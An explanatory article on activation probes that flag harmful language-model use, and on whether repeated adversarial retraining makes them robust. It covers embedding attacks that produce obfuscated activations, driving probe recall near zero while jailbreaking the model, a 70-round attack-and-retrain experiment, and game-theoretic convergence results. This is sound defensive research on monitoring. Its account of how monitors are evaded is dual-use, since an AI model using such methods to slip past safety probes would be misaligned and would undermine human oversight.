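# Repeated adversarial retraining of activation probes that detect harmful use of language models

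## What is an activation probe, and why would it need retraining against attacks?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and estimates whether some concept is present in that text. Here the concept is harmfulness, as in a request for help with a cyberattack or an answer that provides it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past that training. Developers therefore also use probes, which can catch some of the harmful requests and answers that the training fails to prevent.

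Probes are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect cyberattack requests. This work informed the deployment of probes in its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard in which a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more computation. The safeguard adds roughly 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

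An attacker can search for inputs that make the model misbehave while the probe's score stays low. The obvious response is to add those inputs to the probe's training data, retrain it, attack it again and repeat. The question is whether this cycle ever produces a probe that resists new attacks.

### Activations and how to fit a probe to them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from a running vector, called the residual stream, doing its computation and adding the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. It has from hundreds of entries in small models to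 tens of thousands in large ones. From here on, "activation" usually means the residual stream at one layer for one token.

To fit a probe, a developer collects texts with the labels "harmful" and "benign", runs them through the model, saves the activations and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest classifier is linear. For an activation $a$ it computes the score

$$s(a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

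where $w$ is a vector with one weight for each entry of $a$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The developer also picks a threshold $\tau$, and the probe flags the text when $s(a) > \tau$. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as an activation lies further along it.

Three kinds of probe recur in this literature:

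- A mean-difference probe takes the average harmful activation, subtracts the average benign one, and uses the result as $w$. It needs no optimisation at all.
- A logistic-regression probe has the same linear form, but the developer searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when the probe is confidently wrong.
- An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) puts at least one layer of non-linear units between the activation and the score, so the boundary between harmful and benign can bend.

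Fitting a linear probe takes little data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a usable direction in each of 12 models from 100 labelled examples per class. However, the direction found using last-token activations was almost at right angles to the one found at the same layer using the maximum over all tokens, and removing the last-token direction left the other essentially intact. A probe therefore finds a direction that separates its training examples, but this doesn't show that the model represents harm only in that direction.

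### Reading the prompt, reading the answer, and flagging the unusual

Probes also differ in which tokens they cover. An input-based probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request. A generation-based probe uses the tokens of the answer. When a probe covers many tokens, the developer has to combine their scores into one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways to do this, including taking the mean, the maximum or only the last token's score. Cunningham and colleagues need a classification while the model is still writing its answer, so their probe produces a score at every token. In training they average the scores over a sliding window, because otherwise a single token with an unusually high score could cause a harmless conversation to be flagged.

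Input-based probes are quicker, since they can stop a request before the model answers it, but they may miss some attacks. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, compared defences on seven models and concluded that those acting only on the prompt are structurally blind to prefilling, an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. This does not seem to hold for every input-based probe. When Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tested prefilling in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, their input-based logistic-regression and MLP probes caught every case, presumably because the prompt still contained the harmful request in plain words. The case for also reading the answer is strongest when the prompt looks innocent.

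An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can read either part of the conversation. The developer fits it on benign activations only, and it flags activations that look unlike them. For example, the Gaussian detector of Bailey and colleagues estimates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of benign activations, where the covariance records how much the entries vary, separately and together. It scores a new activation $a$ by its squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance, $(a-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$, divided by the number of entries. Such a detector needs no examples of harm, but it can flag requests that are unusual and harmless. The term "monitor" covers both probes and OOD detectors.

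### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

A monitor that flags everything catches every harmful request, so the share of harmful requests a monitor catches means little without its false alarm rate. The usual measure in this work is recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a developer has 1,000 benign and 100 harmful conversations and sets the threshold so that at most 10 of the benign ones score above it. If 93 of the harmful ones score above the same threshold, recall at 1% FPR is 93%.

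Bailey and colleagues give two reasons for measuring it this way. A defender can set the threshold using only benign data, without needing samples of future attacks. And a monitor with many more false alarms would be unusable, because few companies would deploy one that rejects a tenth of harmless requests. The common alternative, AUROC (the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate), averages recall over all false positive rates, including those too high for practical use, so a monitor with an AUROC of 95% might still catch almost nothing at a 1% false positive rate.

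Even a 1% false positive rate is high. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with that rate raises about a hundred false alarms for each harmful request it could catch. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in the trial that Cunningham and colleagues report. In that system, however, an initial flag from the probe only triggers a closer check, so the probe can use a looser threshold than one that blocks requests by itself.

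The recall figure also depends on which benign conversations the developer used. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the paper's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Bailey and colleagues did make their benign set harder by including harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake.

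### Obfuscated activations

The central concept, obfuscated activations, comes from the same paper. An input $x$ produces activations $R(x)$, and a monitor $D$ gives them a score $D(R(x))$. The activations of an adversarial input are obfuscated against $D$ if this score is low even though the concept that $D$ should detect is clearly present.

The definition is relative to a particular monitor $D$ because activations that fool one monitor may still set off another. It also requires the concept to be present because the attacker wants harmful behaviour as well as a low score, so a prompt that gets a low score and a polite refusal does not count as a success. Bailey and colleagues therefore always report both the monitor's recall and the jailbreak rate, which they measure by having a separate grader judge the model's answers.

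The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see and change. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can mount an embedding attack, which alters the model's input vectors directly, using values that may not correspond to any text. This is the strongest attack considered here, but it is mainly a worst-case test for defenders, since someone running their own copy of a model could leave the monitor out. Customers of a hosted model can only send text. Some text-only attackers have "gray-box" access, which means they see the model's output probabilities and the probe's score, while others get less feedback.

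*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) makes further distinctions among these weaker attackers. It calls an attacker adaptive if they use the scores or decisions of some monitor of the relevant kind while constructing the attack. A black-box adaptive attacker can query the deployed monitor, while a no-box attacker knows only how the monitoring method works and has to practise on a substitute. Attacks developed on a substitute may still work on the deployed monitor. Bailey and colleagues found that embedding attacks aimed at a logistic-regression probe also got past MLP probes, but transfer was inconsistent, and attacks aimed at probes did not fool out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors.

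### Good against ordinary jailbreaks, poor against attacks on the probe

Probes work well when nobody is trying to evade them. Bailey and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, using benign and plainly harmful conversations but no jailbreaks. They then collected successful jailbreaks of seven types against the model and measured how many the probes caught.

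| Probe | Tokens read | Average recall at 1% FPR | Recall on the worst jailbreak type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | Prompt | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression | Prompt | 84.5% | 58.8% |
| MLP | Prompt | 90.4% | 66.3% |
| Mean-difference | Answer | 71.9% | 23.1% |
| Logistic regression | Answer | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| MLP | Answer | 96.3% | 90.0% |

All but the crude mean-difference probe usually achieved at least 90% recall on attacks that were not in their training data. Every type of probe performed better with access to the model's answer. These jailbreaks evidently bypassed the model's refusal training, but the probes could still detect most of them.

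Probes are more vulnerable to attacks that target them as well as the model. Embedding attacks of this kind could often cut a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model about 90% of the time. In the example above, the probe would lose all 93 catches but still raise the 10 false alarms. A single embedding attack also worked on requests that hadn't been used to construct it. Text-only attackers with gray-box access were less successful. They lowered every probe's recall, but only partially in some cases, and the researchers had to search for a new text for each request because they found none that worked on all of them. They tried only 20 requests this way, so the text results are much less precise than the embedding results.

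The paper first appeared in December 2024. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It keeps the main result and adds the finding that some probe designs resist attacks better than others, though none fully solves the problem.

A probe can be more robust than a text classifier and still fall to a determined attacker. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that probes withstand adversarial pressure better than classifiers that read text, at every level of attacker access. But the Gemini team's experience suggests that probes remain vulnerable. Kramár and colleagues improved their probes considerably on long prompts, yet concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

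### Adversarial training

If a probe fails on inputs unlike its training data, the natural remedy is to train it on those inputs. Machine learning has a standard form for this idea, adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

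In the inner part of the formula, the attacker takes an example $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$, within a set $S$ of permitted changes, that makes the classifier's error $L$ as large as possible. In the outer part, the defender chooses the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to make that worst-case error as small as possible on average ($\mathbb{E}$) over the data. If the defender could drive the worst-case error to nearly zero, practically no permitted attack would succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee covers only the changes in $S$, and in practice it also depends on the attacker's search finding something close to the true worst case.

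Mądry and colleagues worked with images, where $S$ contained small changes to the pixels. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their classifiers got more than 89% of handwritten digits right, but only 46% of the small colour photographs in a harder dataset. Adversarial training helped, but the classifiers were still far from fully robust on the photographs.

A defender of a language model can apply the formula to a probe or to the model itself. For a probe, $\theta$ stands for the probe's parameters, the model's weights stay fixed, and the attacker may use only changes that keep the model misbehaving. Alternating the two steps gives the probe retraining loop, in which the defender refits the probe on all the attacks found so far. Bailey and colleagues ran this loop for more than 70 rounds, and new attacks still got past the probe at the end. Applying the formula to the model gives latent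 adversarial training (LAT), in which $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the attacker perturbs the model's internal activations, and the defender trains the model to behave well despite the perturbations. Refitting a probe is quick and doesn't change the model's answers. Retraining the model takes longer and can change its answers for all users, including those who never asked for anything harmful.

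## How does the retraining loop work, and what happened over 70 rounds?

Each round of the probe retraining loop tests the current probe with a new attack and then adds that attack to the training data. In the 70-round run by Bailey and colleagues, the probes learned to detect every earlier attack, but a new attack could still evade them.

### The defender's side of the loop

The defender needs plainly harmful requests, benign requests for training, and a second set of benign requests that never enters training and serves only to set the threshold. The attacks come from a red team, meaning people or software that attack the system on the defender's behalf. The loop then runs as follows:

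1. Fit a first probe on the activations of the plainly harmful and benign requests. Set the threshold so that the probe flags at most 1% of the second benign set.
2. Receive a fresh attack, which the red team has optimised against the current probe.
3. Before changing anything, measure how often the attack makes the model misbehave and how many of those cases the probe catches.
4. Add the attack's activations to the stored set of harmful examples.
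5. Refit the probe on the whole stored set plus the benign training data.
6. Reset the threshold on the second benign set and return to step 2.

Step 5 can be written as a formula. Let $B$ be the benign training activations, $H$ the plainly harmful ones, and $A_i$ the activations from the attack in round $i$. After $t$ rounds the defender chooses the probe parameters

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{a \in B} \ell(D_\theta(a), 0) + \sum_{a \in H \cup A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_t} \ell(D_\theta(a), 1)\right]$$

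where $D_\theta(a)$ is the probe's score for activation $a$ and $\ell$ is cross-entropy, with 0 as the correct label for benign and 1 for harmful. The min-max formula for adversarial training asks for a low error on the worst attack that exists. Step 5 only lowers the error on a finite list of attacks that somebody has already found, and the defender hopes that the list comes to represent the rest.

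The measurement in step 3 has to come before the refit, because once an attack is in the training data, a high score on it shows only that the probe could fit that attack.

The threshold needs resetting after each refit because the scale of the scores changes, so a score of 0.7 may correspond to a different false positive rate from one probe to the next. Benign traffic also varies. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* advises anyone deploying a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false positive rate on their own data.

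The defender can store the attack inputs and recompute their activations when needed, which gives the same values as long as the model's weights don't change. Cunningham and colleagues preferred to recompute activations during probe training because storing and loading them took far longer.

### Why the probe needs old attacks and enough capacity

Refitting the probe only on the newest attack might make it stop detecting older ones. A probe that misses even one older attack offers little protection, because an attacker can save every past attack and try them all again.

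However, keeping every attack makes the probe's task harder each round. Suppose, as a toy example, that an activation is a single number $a$. Benign activations lie near 0, the first attack produces activations near +3, and the second produces activations near −3. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a weight. If the weight is positive, the second attack scores lower than benign requests, and if it is negative, the first attack does. No linear probe can therefore flag both attacks without also flagging benign requests. A probe that takes the larger of $a$ and $-a$ can separate the attacks from benign requests, because it scores both attacks near 3 and benign requests near 0. An MLP probe can also do this, because its decision boundary can be nonlinear.

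This is why Bailey and colleagues did not use a single linear probe in their loop. If such a probe had failed, they couldn't have told whether the attacker had found a new attack or the probe had reached the limit of its capacity.

Extra capacity can lead to more false alarms. A probe with 70 directions could flag a request when any one of them gives a high score. If each direction independently flagged 0.1% of benign requests, the whole probe would flag $1 - 0.999^{70}$, or about 6.8%. To keep the total at 1%, the defender would have to limit each direction to about 0.014%, which requires stricter thresholds that more harmful activations could score below. Real directions overlap, so the effect is probably smaller, but a defender who skips step 6 could mistake a rise in false alarms for a rise in robustness.

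### How to measure progress

The clearest record of the loop is a table showing how every probe performs against every attack. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives recall at a 1% false positive rate. Probe 0 was trained without any attacks. The red team optimised Attack 1 against Probe 0, the defender then trained Probe 1 with Attack 1 in its data, and each later round repeated these two steps.

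| Invented figures | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 0 | **0%** | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Probe 1 | 100% | **3%** | 30% | 25% |
| Probe 2 | 100% | 100% | **1%** | 40% |
| Probe 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | **2%** |
| Probe 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak rate of the attack | 91% | 88% | 90% | 89% |

The bold figures show each probe's recall on the fresh attack against it. They stay near zero, so the defender has made no progress. If retraining were working, they might instead rise from 0% to 35%, 70% and 90%. Probe 4's high recall doesn't show that the defender has won, because Probe 4 trained on all four attacks and nobody has attacked it yet. A probe can have high recall on past attacks whether or not retraining is working.

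The cells to the right of the bold figures show how older probes perform against later attacks. Probe 0 catches 45% of Attack 4, while Probe 3 misses almost all of it. Attack 4 therefore exploits the weaknesses of the probe the red team aimed it at, rather than being stronger in general.

The bottom row is there because recall could also improve for the bad reason that the attack has stopped working on the model. If $j$ is an attack's jailbreak rate and $r$ is the probe's recall on the successful jailbreaks, the share of requests that yield a harmful answer without being flagged is $j(1-r)$. For Attack 4 against Probe 3, that is $0.89 \times 0.98$, or about 87%.

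Mitra recommends computing the detection rate $r$ only on successful jailbreaks, meaning outputs that a judge has labelled harmful. Suppose an attack on 100 requests produces 50 harmful answers and 50 refusals, and the probe flags 50 of the 100. Its overall detection rate is 50% whether it flagged all the harmful answers or only the refusals, in which case every harmful answer reaches the attacker.

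*FORK* (2026) provides a real table of this kind for a guardrail, a separate safety filter that is not an activation probe. The attacker and the guardrail each went through four updates, and every version of the attacker was then tested against every version of the guardrail. The attacker from the second update did best against the guardrail from the third, even though a newer attacker was available by then. A defender who tests only the latest attacker could therefore miss a more effective older one.

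### What a sound test reports

A table like this is only as good as the attacks in it. A claim that retraining has made a probe robust should come with at least the following:

- Results on fresh attacks, including one optimised against the final probe after its last refit. Standard jailbreaks are no substitute. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-examined JBShield, a defence that looks for jailbreaks in a model's activations and had reported an attack success rate of 0%. An attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against its detector. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests its models with two standard jailbreak methods and acknowledges that these can't establish security, because neither was adapted to the defence.
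- Several restarts, meaning searches that begin from different random starting points. One search may fail by chance, and the defender would then credit the probe with a robustness it lacks. The whole loop needs repeating too. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) ran each version of its attacker-defender training once. Two versions with identical settings through the second iteration already differed by 0.16 on its measure of attack diversity, so chance alone can produce sizeable differences.
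- The attack budget, such as the number of attempts or the computing time. The new detector that *Revisiting JBShield* proposes held the strongest attacker to a 7% success rate at 13 times the computational cost. The 7% would mean much less if the attacker had stopped early.
- Performance on attack types that were absent from training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) ran five rounds of attack and retraining on a classifier that looks for hidden AI training runs in hardware readings. The rounds produced 20 families of evasion strategy, and the evaluation tested each family on a classifier trained on the other 19. *AgentRedBench* (2026) used the same design for a guard that protects AI agents, and its recall on the missing types was 82% to 89%.
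- Benign cases wrongly flagged, both overall and among harmless requests that resemble attacks. Mitra suggests attaching the attack text to benign requests and counting how often the defence still stops the model. If it stops nearly all of them, it has learned to recognise the attack text and may know little about harm.

Automated attacks may also miss vulnerabilities that people find. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their own testing that periodic human red-teaming must complement synthetic tests. Some of the jailbreaks they found came from infrastructure bugs, which probe training would not fix.

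The choice of success measure can hide changes in how often attacks succeed. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, every version had reached 100% by iteration 24 on a measure that counted success as at least one of eight attacks working. After that, the measure couldn't show whether the success rate of individual attacks was still rising. A defender who checks only whether any attack succeeds would similarly miss the improvement if a probe cut the attacker's success rate from 90% to 10%.

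### The 70-round experiment

Bailey and colleagues ran the loop to find out how many ways a model can represent harmfulness. If there were only a few kinds of obfuscated activation, the probe should soon learn to detect them all, and new attacks should start to fail.

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all the probes were input-based. In each round, the attacker used an embedding attack, which appended a block of input vectors to harmful requests. The defender then trained a new probe on the activations from this attack and all previous ones.

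They tried two kinds of probe. The first was an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units. The second was an ensemble of mean-difference probes that gained one member each round. The new member's direction ran from the average benign activation to the average activation under the latest attack. The ensemble scored each incoming activation by its highest cosine similarity to any stored direction. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Because the ensemble never dropped a direction, it couldn't forget an old attack in the way a refitted probe might.

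The defender could always reach perfect recall on the attacks from previous rounds, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new attack that fooled the newest probe. The same was true of the MLP and the ensemble.

The final MLP gave consistently high scores to the attacks from all earlier rounds, so it evidently had enough capacity to detect them all. But the final attack scored as low as benign data, so the defender could not have caught it by lowering the threshold without also flagging benign requests.

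The attacks also kept working on the model. The jailbreak rate stayed high throughout against the MLP, but against the ensemble it became much noisier and seemed to level off at an average of around 50%.

Bailey and colleagues conclude that obfuscated activations are abundant, and that there is no single direction or other simple representation that a probe could use to recognise harmful requests reliably. They add that the ensemble result arguably means there are more directions for harmfulness than the 70 or so rounds could cover. They saw no clear sign that the defender was improving, but they couldn't rule out that a much longer run would converge, with the attacker running out of obfuscated activations and the probe becoming robust. Seventy rounds without a visible trend is good evidence against quick convergence, but it doesn't show what would happen after several thousand.

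The inference about directions for harmfulness is less certain than the result. The paper describes each new direction in the ensemble as separating attacked harmful requests from benign requests, and nothing suggests that the benign ones carried the attacker's extra input vectors. The difference between the two groups therefore reflects both the harm and the attack. A probe could get perfect recall on old attacks partly by detecting traces of those input vectors, which would help explain why it missed a new set. Mitra's control, which attaches the attack to benign requests, would help separate the effect of the harm from that of the attack. The probe missed the fresh attack either way, so the practical outcome for a defender is the same. But if some of the directions represent past attacks, the experiment gives a weaker estimate of how many ways the model can represent harm.

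These details come from the preprint. Bailey and colleagues call their overall results "nuanced" in the abstract of the ICLR version, but they do not withdraw the finding on retraining there.

### Why was the jailbreak rate lower against the ensemble?

A jailbreak rate of 50% is well below the roughly 90% that embedding attacks often reached against probes without retraining. Having to evade the ensemble may have made it harder to jailbreak the model, or the lower rate may be an accident of how the attack searched.

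Bailey and colleagues suspect that the noise comes from random optimisation failures in their attack, and they doubt that the two probes differ fundamentally. The noise fits this explanation, since an obstacle that affected every attack equally should lower the rate fairly steadily instead of making it jump around. The ensemble may also be hard for a search to attack, because its score depends on whichever stored direction is closest to the activation, and which one is closest can change abruptly.

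Alternatively, the attacker may have faced a trade-off. Every round added a direction that the next attack had to avoid, and an activation that avoids all of them might be less effective at making the model comply. Bailey and colleagues found such a trade-off in a separate experiment, in which Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, wrote database queries in SQL while an attack hid this from probes. When the attack had to fool probes at more layers, the model still wrote SQL, but more of it was wrong. They call this an "obfuscation tax" in the ICLR version.

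The SQL result doesn't transfer easily to harmful requests, however. The authors consider complying with a harmful request a simpler behaviour than writing correct SQL. If each new direction made jailbreaking harder, the jailbreak rate should have kept falling as the ensemble grew, but it seemed to level off. The MLP also had to detect every past attack, yet its jailbreak rate showed no comparable drop. Optimisation failure therefore looks like the better explanation, though the evidence is thin.

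A direct test would be to give the attacker several restarts and a larger budget in each round against the ensemble, and keep the best attack. If the jailbreak rate returned to around 90%, the earlier attacks would have failed because of bad luck in the search, but if it stayed near 50% however hard the attacker tried, the ensemble itself would be making jailbreaks harder to find.

If the attacker's search fails only by chance, the attacker can discard the result and start again, so the ensemble would only delay the attack. If the ensemble really limits the attacker, then retraining has roughly halved the number of harmful answers the attacker can get. That would be useful, but half of the harmful requests would still succeed, and the newest probe would still miss them.

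### How far the result reaches

The experiment covered one model with 8 billion parameters and used only input-based probes, although Bailey and colleagues found in their other experiments that probes on the model's answer were harder to fool. The attacker was also very strong. The defender might have done better in a loop with text-only attacks, which are weaker, but the experiment didn't include one.

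The experiment has gaps when judged by the checklist above. The paper describes one run of the loop for each kind of probe and mentions no repeats, and all the attacks were of a single type. But most of these gaps would matter more if the probe had appeared to withstand the attacks. Extra restarts, a larger budget or new types of attack could only have helped the attacker, who was already succeeding, so the main result is fairly secure for the setting tested.

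A more important omission for a defender is how much effort each attack took. The paper tracks recall and jailbreak rates over the rounds but doesn't report whether later attacks took longer to find. If the attacker had needed ten times as much computation in round 70 as in round 1, retraining would have made attacks harder to find, and neither measure would show it.

Nobody seems to have published a replication or a longer run with activation probes. The closest comparisons come from guardrails that read text rather than activations, so they can't confirm or overturn the result for probes. In *DARWIN* (2026), the attacker adds new jailbreak strategies to a pool each round and adjusts which one to try after a failure, and the guardrail trains on the resulting attacks. The guardrail therefore faces a growing variety of methods, whereas the attacker in the 70-round experiment used the same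 method throughout. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) followed a guardrail in a production system through six rounds of retraining, using attacks from live traffic. Each round generated harmful and benign examples in pairs, which should make it harder for the guardrail to succeed by recognising the surface form of an attack.

The guardrail in *FORK* improved at first. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the success rate within five attempts fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after its second, a total drop of about a third. The next two updates brought no further improvement, and the rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The guardrail also interfered less with legitimate work, as the share of benign tasks completed during attacks rose from 58.1% to 64.1% over the first two updates. These attackers worked through text and had no access to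 a model's input vectors, which may be why the guardrail improved at all. But the evaluation used the same 65 cases as the training, each accounting for about 1.5 percentage points, so the gains could well be smaller on new cases.

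## Does theory say the loop must settle?

No known theorem guarantees that the probe retraining loop ends with a robust probe. The closest results assume that some probe of the chosen type separates, with a margin, benign activations from every harmful activation the attacker can reach. Under that assumption, a suitable refitting method limits how many times the attacker can succeed. Whether such a probe exists for a real language model is an open question, and the limit could be far above 70 rounds.

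### Three senses of convergence

Saying that the loop "converges" could mean any of the following:

- The attacker stops succeeding, so every fresh attack fails against the newest probe.
- The attacker's success rate settles at a fixed level, which might be 0% or 90%.
- The probe's parameters stop changing from one round to the next.

A defender wants the attacker to stop succeeding, but many theorems about games show only that the success rate settles, possibly at a high level. In the 70-round experiment, the attacker kept fooling the MLP probe and the jailbreak rate stayed high, so the loop had arguably already settled at a level that is useless to the defender.

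Stable parameters are weak evidence too. The refitting formula weights all stored attacks equally, so the attack from round 1,000 gets only about a thousandth of the total weight. If a probe lacks the capacity to fit all the stored attacks, its parameters may barely change between rounds even though each new attack still gets through.

### New attacks, not a repeating cycle

In some games, the players repeat the same cycle of moves. For example, rock-paper-scissors players who always counter the opponent's last move go from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. The probe retraining loop can't cycle like this if the defender keeps every old attack and the probe can fit them all, because then no attack succeeds twice. The defender in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues met both conditions, but the probes still failed because the attacker kept finding new attacks for as long as the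 experiment ran.

The loop must therefore end if the number of possible attacks is finite, but this has little practical value. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{80}$ possible texts of 16 tokens, and embedding attacks aren't limited to text. The loop can end in a reasonable time only if each refit covers many untried attacks.

### Alternating best responses may never settle

Adversarial training can go on forever even when a robust classifier exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple case. It treats adversarial training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players alternate best responses: the attacker changes the data in the way that most harms the current classifier, and the defender then fits the classifier that does best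 on the changed data.

In their game every example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and a list of numerical features. Feature $i$ has an average of $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, and within a class the features vary independently. The defender picks the weights $w$ of a linear classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; 1 - y\, w\cdot(x+\delta))\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

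where $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the features $x$. The first term penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second penalises large weights. The attacker can shift each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The most damaging shift for feature $i$ is $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which pushes the two classes towards each other, and past each other if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

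Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$. Suppose $\mu_i = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker moves the average of class +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. The defender, who fits only this changed data, gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker's best shift then reverses, which moves the average from 0.01 to 0.03, and the defender goes back to a positive weight, so the weight changes sign in every round. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights as a whole never converge if there are enough non-robust features, the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, and the data meet some further conditions.

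They also ran the game on artificial data with about 2,000 features. One feature was robust and matched the label 70% of the time, and the rest were weak and non-robust. Alternating training produced a classifier that was right on 100% of unchanged examples and 0% of attacked ones.

A better classifier exists at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, so that the feature averages zero in both classes. The defender then gains nothing by using the feature and gives it a weight of zero. With that weight, no shift of the feature can hurt the defender, so the attacker has no reason to change either. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier and that it ignores all the non-robust features.

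In a linear game the defender can find this classifier by substituting the formula for the worst shift into the objective and minimising it directly. This gave 70% accuracy on the artificial data, with or without an attack. The equilibrium classifier is robust, but it is only as accurate as the robust features allow. If every sign of harmfulness in a model's activations were non-robust, the equilibrium probe's weights would all be zero and it would detect nothing.

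### Which assumptions carry over to probes?

The biggest difference is that the defender in Balcan and colleagues' paper refits only on the latest attack, whereas the defender in the probe retraining loop refits on all attacks so far. For each kind of defender, the table follows the single feature from the example above, starting from a positive weight. It shows the feature's average for class +1 in the data the defender fits and the sign of the resulting weight.

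| Round | Average, latest attack only | Weight | Average, all attacks pooled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | Negative | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | 0.03 | Positive | 0.01 | Positive |
| 3 | −0.01 | Negative | 0.003 | Positive |
| 4 | 0.03 | Positive | 0 | Zero |

If the defender discards old attacks, the feature's weight keeps flipping sign forever. If the defender keeps them, the feature's average across the pooled attacks approaches zero, which is the average the attacker would choose at equilibrium, and the weight approaches zero too. This calculation covers only one feature and proves nothing about the whole game, but it shows why the non-convergence theorem doesn't apply to a defender who keeps old attacks.

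An experiment in the same paper supports a similar conclusion. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones and varied how far the defender adjusted the weights in each round. Alternating training was about as robust as minimising the worst-case loss directly when the defender made one small adjustment per round. Its accuracy under attack fell by 10% with two adjustments and by almost 20% with three. This is probably because a small adjustment preserves much of the effect of earlier attacks, while a large one overwrites it.

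Other assumptions of the linear game also fit probes badly. The game's attacker shifts both classes, but an attacker evading a probe changes only the harmful requests. The game's attacker can also shift each feature separately by a fixed amount. A real attacker has to find an input that produces the shifted activations and still makes the model misbehave, and the search may miss the best input.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain the 70-round result. For probes, it suggests only that a robust probe could still exist after a long run of failed retraining, because the retraining procedure may be at fault.

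### Fictitious play

Game theorists have known for decades that memory on both sides helps. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average payoffs in a finite zero-sum game converge to the value of the game. The value is the payoff that each player can secure by choosing the best random mixture of strategies.

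Suppose the limit on false alarms allows a probe to catch only one of two attacks. Probe A catches attack 1 and misses attack 2, and Probe B does the reverse. An attacker who knows which probe is running always succeeds. If the defender picks between the probes with equal probability for each request, either attack succeeds only half the time. The value of this game is therefore a 50% attack success rate, which the defender cannot achieve with any single probe.

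The probe retraining loop resembles fictitious play only on the defender's side. By refitting on all past attacks with equal weight, the defender responds to the attacker's average behaviour. But the attacker responds only to the latest probe, whereas in fictitious play they would look for the attack that works best on average against all past probes. Robinson's theorem requires both players to respond to each other's average behaviour, so it doesn't cover the loop.

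In the game with two probes, the defender could start with Probe A and lose to attack 2, then switch to Probe B and lose to attack 1. The stored attacks are now evenly split, so the defender may return to Probe A and repeat the cycle. The attacker wins every round, even though the defender has used the two probes equally often and the best possible defence in this game is a random choice between them.

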